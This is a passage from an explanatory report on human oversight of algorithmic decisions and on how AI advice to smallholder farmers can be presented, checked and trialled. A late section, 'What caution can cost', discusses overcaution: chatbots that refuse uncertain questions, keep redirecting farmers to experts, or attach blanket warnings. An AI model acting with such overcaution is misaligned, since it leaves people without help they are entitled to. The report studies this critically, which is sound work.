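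*Meaningful human involvement*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the stricter test. Someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. The ICO looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. Most believed that their managers made the decisions, but managers often read the high-scoring applications carefully and barely looked at the rest. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager glances at applicants whom the software has marked red and rejects them, which legally counts as a decision by the software.

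The same hiring round can include both human and automated decisions, and a single override rate would hide this. Suppose software marks 200 applicants green and 800 red. The manager turns down 60 of those marked green and keeps 2 of those marked red. She has overruled the software in 6.2% of all cases, but in only 0.25% of the cases where it recommended rejection, which is the rate that matters to an applicant marked red.

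### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool safe?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that most depend on oversight that people generally can't provide. Reviewers miss the machine's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The requirement still makes the tool look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it couldn't otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the clerk who approved the result takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it.

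Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine the case and reject it. Under this rule, Poland could not have defended its profiles just by pointing out that clerks were free to change them.

The usual reply is that human review fails when organisations do it badly. In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers must weigh up a recommendation and have the authority to go against it. There is some evidence that review can work under good conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computer's risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. Because of a technical fault, the computer had shown some wrong scores.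 Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a score.

These staff heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, which probably helped them notice scores that didn't fit. The study covers one office and one kind of mistake, so it doesn't refute Green, but it counts against the stronger claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. It also suggests what an agency could offer as the evidence he asks for.

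Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet, since organisations often buy these tools to save time. A manager who spends five minutes on each of 600 applications needs 50 hours. If her employer bought the software to cut that to five hours, she has 30 seconds for each. British law lets the employer admit that the software decides and offer a human review to anyone who asks. That is more honest than a 30-second check, but it helps only the people who ask. If applicants asked as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients are said to have appealed, about one of the 600 would get a review.

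## Can advice be given in ways that leave people more able to choose?

An advisory service can choose how to present its advice, though it can't give a farmer more money or a clerk more time. Its presentation can affect how much the advice influences people, how well they tell good advice from bad, and how well they decide without the adviser. Improving one of these can make another worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers who followed spoken and on-screen directions were worse at orienting themselves and recognising their route than drivers with paper maps. The directions may still have been the easiest way to arrive.

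### Saying what could go wrong

A single expected figure leaves out the risk of loss, which a poor family most needs to know. For the family that was considering $80 of fertiliser, "you will earn an extra $64 a year on average" and "you will gain $100 in four years out of five and lose $80 in the fifth" describe the same bet, but only the second shows that they might have to sell the ox. India's monsoon texts gave probabilities for a similar reason.

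Describing the risk doesn't necessarily discourage farmers. In the Nutrient Expert trial in Nigeria, farmers who saw a range of possible profits used more fertiliser than the control group, while those who saw a single profit figure did not.

Chamberlin and colleagues are now testing whether a chatbot can achieve something similar. They randomly divided 240 Nigerian villages, with 1,680 maize-growing households, into four equal groups:

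| Group | What the chatbot gives | What else farmers get |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | Fertiliser advice, rainfall forecasts and one expected return | Nothing |
| Risk | The same, plus returns in good and bad scenarios | Nothing |
| Risk and video | The same as the risk group | A short video about risk and how to ask the chatbot about it |
| Risk and game | The same as the risk group | A game in which they invest in fertiliser, see what they earn and are encouraged to ask about the odds |

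The trial began in May 2026, runs until the end of 2027, and has no results yet. The video and the game give farmers roughly the same amount of material about risk, so comparing them will show whether practice adds anything to explanation. Every group has a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

Agency is one of the main outcomes, but the researchers list it with trust and satisfaction as part of farmers' experience of the advice, so they may simply ask farmers how much control they felt they had. Asking farmers to plan a season without the chatbot would better test whether they had become more able to choose.

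The trial could also miss modest effects. With 420 households in each group, and some similarity between neighbours, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more in the use of a practice that half of farmers follow.

### Options and reasons that people can check

Offering several options leaves the choice to the user, but it helps only if she can judge which ones are better. The AI business adviser in Kenya gave owners many options, and those with weaker businesses still ended up worse off.

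Shortlists seem to have worked better when people identified objects in blurry pictures. Giacchetta and colleagues compared two earlier experiments by other researchers and found that people who saw a shortlist were about 8 percentage points more accurate than people who had no help. A statistical method set how many of 16 possible labels to show, with a target of including the right one 95% of the time, so a long list was a sign that the model's prediction was uncertain. But the gain may have come from other differences between the two experiments, or from getting any help at all, since the comparison didn't include people who always saw a single recommended label.

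Letting people decide when to see advice isn't always best either. In Giacchetta and colleagues' own experiment with the pictures, people could see the shortlist for only some of their 20 images. They got 80% right when a program chose the images where help was most likely to be useful, and 77% when they chose for themselves. With emails, who chose made no clear difference.

Reasons help when they make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A farmer with a leaf colour chart can check "Your leaves are paler than panel three" by looking, but "Our model predicts a nitrogen deficit" doesn't make the advice easier to check.

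A service can also point out what its advice takes for granted. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI's help and reviewed its plan for each one. Prompting them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance more than asking them "what if" questions or doing both, and it didn't increase mental effort. Wu might have noticed the problem with his herbicide if the chatbot had told him, "This plan assumes that your crop tolerates fomesafen, as soybeans do."

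### Practising on a virtual farm

A simulation lets farmers try far more options than an adviser could explain. CGIAR's *Virtual learning for real farmers*, a proposal for a simulation app, contrasts this approach with simply giving farmers recommendations. It also points out that farmers can experiment in the app without first paying for inputs.

Tjernström, Lybbert and colleagues tested the idea in western Kenya in 2017 (*Learning by (virtually) doing*, 2021). They recruited 200 farmers and analysed results for 175. Each farmer divided a budget between lime and two fertilisers, DAP and CAN. She then used an app called MahindiMaster to grow maize on a virtual copy of her own field, based on a soil sample and local weather records. In each virtual season, which took under a minute, she chose the inputs, watched the crop grow and saw the harvest and the cost per bag. After at least nine seasons,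 she could change how she had divided her budget, and she then received the real inputs, scaled down to suit a plot of about 10 metres by 10 metres.

| Average order, before scaling down | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| DAP | 36.9 kg | 26.5 kg |
| CAN | 40.1 kg | 40.5 kg |
| Lime | 54.9 kg | 96.8 kg |

The average field had a pH of 6.45 and didn't need lime, so the extra lime is not in itself a success. More encouragingly, farmers changed their orders in both directions. Of the 49 who had ordered lime before the game, 25 dropped it, and 43 others added it. Farmers with soil below pH 5.5 ended up ordering about 150 kg more lime than those with soil above pH 7. The staff who ran the sessions didn't know whose soil was acidic, so they couldn't have steered the right farmers towards lime. But the link between acidity and the change in each farmer's spending on lime was weaker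 and could have been chance.

The same farmers had earlier received printed soil results with fertiliser recommendations, and most seem not to have understood them. The game may have taught them something the printed results could not. But Tjernström and colleagues had no control group, and simply playing a game that features lime could make farmers curious to try lime.

The game may also have made farmers too optimistic. Their virtual harvests averaged 1,344 kg an acre, while they had reported about 484 kg from their real fields in earlier surveys. Part of the gap probably comes from the weather, since farmers usually picked good rain when the game let them choose. After playing, they expected a 58% higher yield with their normal fertiliser than they had before. The study ended when they placed their orders, so it doesn't show whether they farmed better. The method is also more expensive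 than a text message, because each farmer needed a soil test, a tablet and personal help to get started.

### Trying it on a small plot

A real test plot is slower, but it includes the farmer's own soil, weeds and mistakes. In *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture*, Laajaj and Macours (2024) followed ten farmers in each of 96 Kenyan villages for six seasons. In 48 randomly chosen villages, the farmers hosted a trial on their own land for three seasons, with an agronomist's guidance. Each trial had six subplots, which measured about 4.5 by 5 metres each according to the study's online appendix. One subplot had none of the new inputs, and the other five had different combinations of them.

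Farmers who hosted trials learned more about farming and gradually used more of the tested inputs on the rest of their land, but at first their estimated profits fell. Laajaj and Macours think this happened because changing one input means adjusting others. For example, the best number of seeds per hole depends on the variety. Farmers discovered some good combinations and made new mistakes. The effect on profits improved over time, and by the last season it was positive for the less skilled farmers.

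This is some of the best evidence that a way of advising can improve what farmers do on their own, since the researchers kept measuring for three seasons after the trials ended. It also shows that learning can be difficult. More skilled farmers learned more, and their later choices followed the results on their own plots. Less skilled farmers' choices did not follow their results, and these farmers tended to take up new inputs one or two seasons after the others.

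A farmer can run a simpler test by fertilising one strip and leaving the next one alone, but the result of a single season can be misleading. Suppose the yields of two identical strips typically differ by 20% through luck, and the fertiliser really adds 15%. The fertilised strip will still yield less in almost one season in four. If she averages three seasons, the chance of being misled falls to about one in ten.

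Fast and obvious damage is much easier to detect. If Wu had first sprayed just one of his 150 mu and waited a day, he would have lost roughly $130 instead of $20,000. A small trial can't help a farmer decide whether to sow this week or next, because by the time she sees the result, it is too late to choose.

### Asking for the farmer's plan first

A chatbot can ask "What were you planning to do?" before it answers. This adds one message and shows the farmer where she and the chatbot disagree. If she is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 80% of the time on choices between two options, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chatbot is wrong in 27% of the cases where they disagree and 14% of those where they agree. If she only has time to check some of its answers, she should check the disagreements, which she can identify only if she forms a view before reading the advice.

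The evidence for this approach comes from other kinds of task and is mixed. *AI Watchdog* classes it as a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. In one-off decisions, such features have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of them failed in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. The physicians who used CORA had also answered every question alone first, and still gave up 23 right answers.

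### Sending risky advice to an expert

An expert can catch mistakes that a farmer has no way to recognise. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested an app in Ghana that drafts advice from a farmer's pest report and sends it to a local extension officer, who can correct it before the farmer acts.

Officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions and made substantive changes to 19, or 14%. In 16 of these, they changed advice about pesticides, for example by adding local brand names or exact dilution rates. Many of the corrections made the advice easier to use and may not have prevented any harm. The officers may also have missed mistakes, and Li and colleagues would not have noticed because they treated an officer's approval as proof that a draft was correct. Planting a few known errors among the drafts would have tested whether officers caught them.

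The researchers also surveyed 36 farmers, 34 of whom agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. That is too few to conclude much about farmers in Ghana, and there was no comparison group that received unchecked advice. The answers are also about trust, which a careless check might raise as much as a careful one.

The main drawback is the time officers would spend on checks. The 30 officers in the study supported an average of 1,481 farmers each. If every farmer sent two reports a season and each check took five minutes, an officer would spend about 247 hours, or six working weeks, checking them. Checking only the riskiest tenth would take about 25 hours. A service could reserve checks for advice that is expensive or impossible to undo, such as spraying a whole field, and let the chatbot answer questions about weeding directly.

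### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, to behave, including when it gives advice. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If it disagrees with what someone wants, it can voice its concerns but should generally still help in the way they asked. It should not encourage people to rely on it except in ways they "would endorse on reflection." By that standard, Claude could tell a farmer the dose if that is all she wants, but if she wants to work out doses herself, it should help her learn how.

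OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, states that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. For example, the question "How much fomesafen should I spray over my sesame?" falsely assumes that fomesafen should be sprayed over sesame at all.

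Anthropic and OpenAI both want users to make their own decisions. Anthropic puts more emphasis on whether relying on the model is good for the person in the long run, and OpenAI on keeping the model objective. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Farmers may get less protection from these rules than people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, because other organisations often build farm chatbots on top of such models. OpenAI lets those developers override most of its guidelines. Anthropic tells Claude to follow a business's restrictions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, though businesses can't remove certain protections for users. A seed company might therefore be able to limit a chatbot to recommending the company's own varieties, and the farmer might never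 see that instruction.

Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always follow the ones they wrote. In the British trial, instructing GPT-4o to follow good practice on safety did not clearly change how many people said they took its advice.

A rule about admitting limits matters most when a model can't answer a question reliably. Suppose it can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions from farmers. If it guesses at the other 20 and gets them all wrong, a fifth of its answers are wrong. If it guesses at ten and replies that it can't answer the other ten, a ninth are wrong. If it never guesses, all its answers are right, but 20 farmers have to look elsewhere for help.

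### What caution can cost

Those 20 farmers may not find anyone better to ask. Two-thirds of the farmers in the Ghanaian survey said they bought sprays from a local shop without advice before they had the app. A chatbot that keeps telling them to consult an expert may send them back to the shop. Askell and colleagues similarly write that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe".

Warnings can also stop people from following good advice. Suppose that following a recommendation gains 90 farmers in 100 an extra $20 each and costs the other ten $50 each. If everyone follows it, the average gain is $13. If a warning deters 60% of the farmers who would lose but also 40% of those who would gain, the average gain falls to $8.80. If the possible loss is $200 instead, the same warning turns an average loss of $2 into a gain of $2.80. The warning raises the average only when the possible loss is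 more than $120. This is an argument for strong warnings about herbicides and few or none about weeding. People can also easily stop noticing a warning that appears on every message, like the small print above Wu's chat.

Services may have commercial reasons not to encourage caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an adviser's mistake were less willing to return to that adviser, even though someone had corrected the mistake.

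A large trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign farmers to receive plain advice, the same advice with its risks and assumptions, the same advice with an expert check on dangerous steps, or no advice. They would compare profits and heavy losses, with separate results for the poorest farmers, who have the most to lose from both bad and missed advice. Detecting a fall in the share of farmers with heavy losses from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 farmers in each group, which is feasible for a service with millions of users. The researchers could then pause the service for a season, with the farmers' agreement, and compare what each group did without it to see whether any version had made farmers better at deciding.
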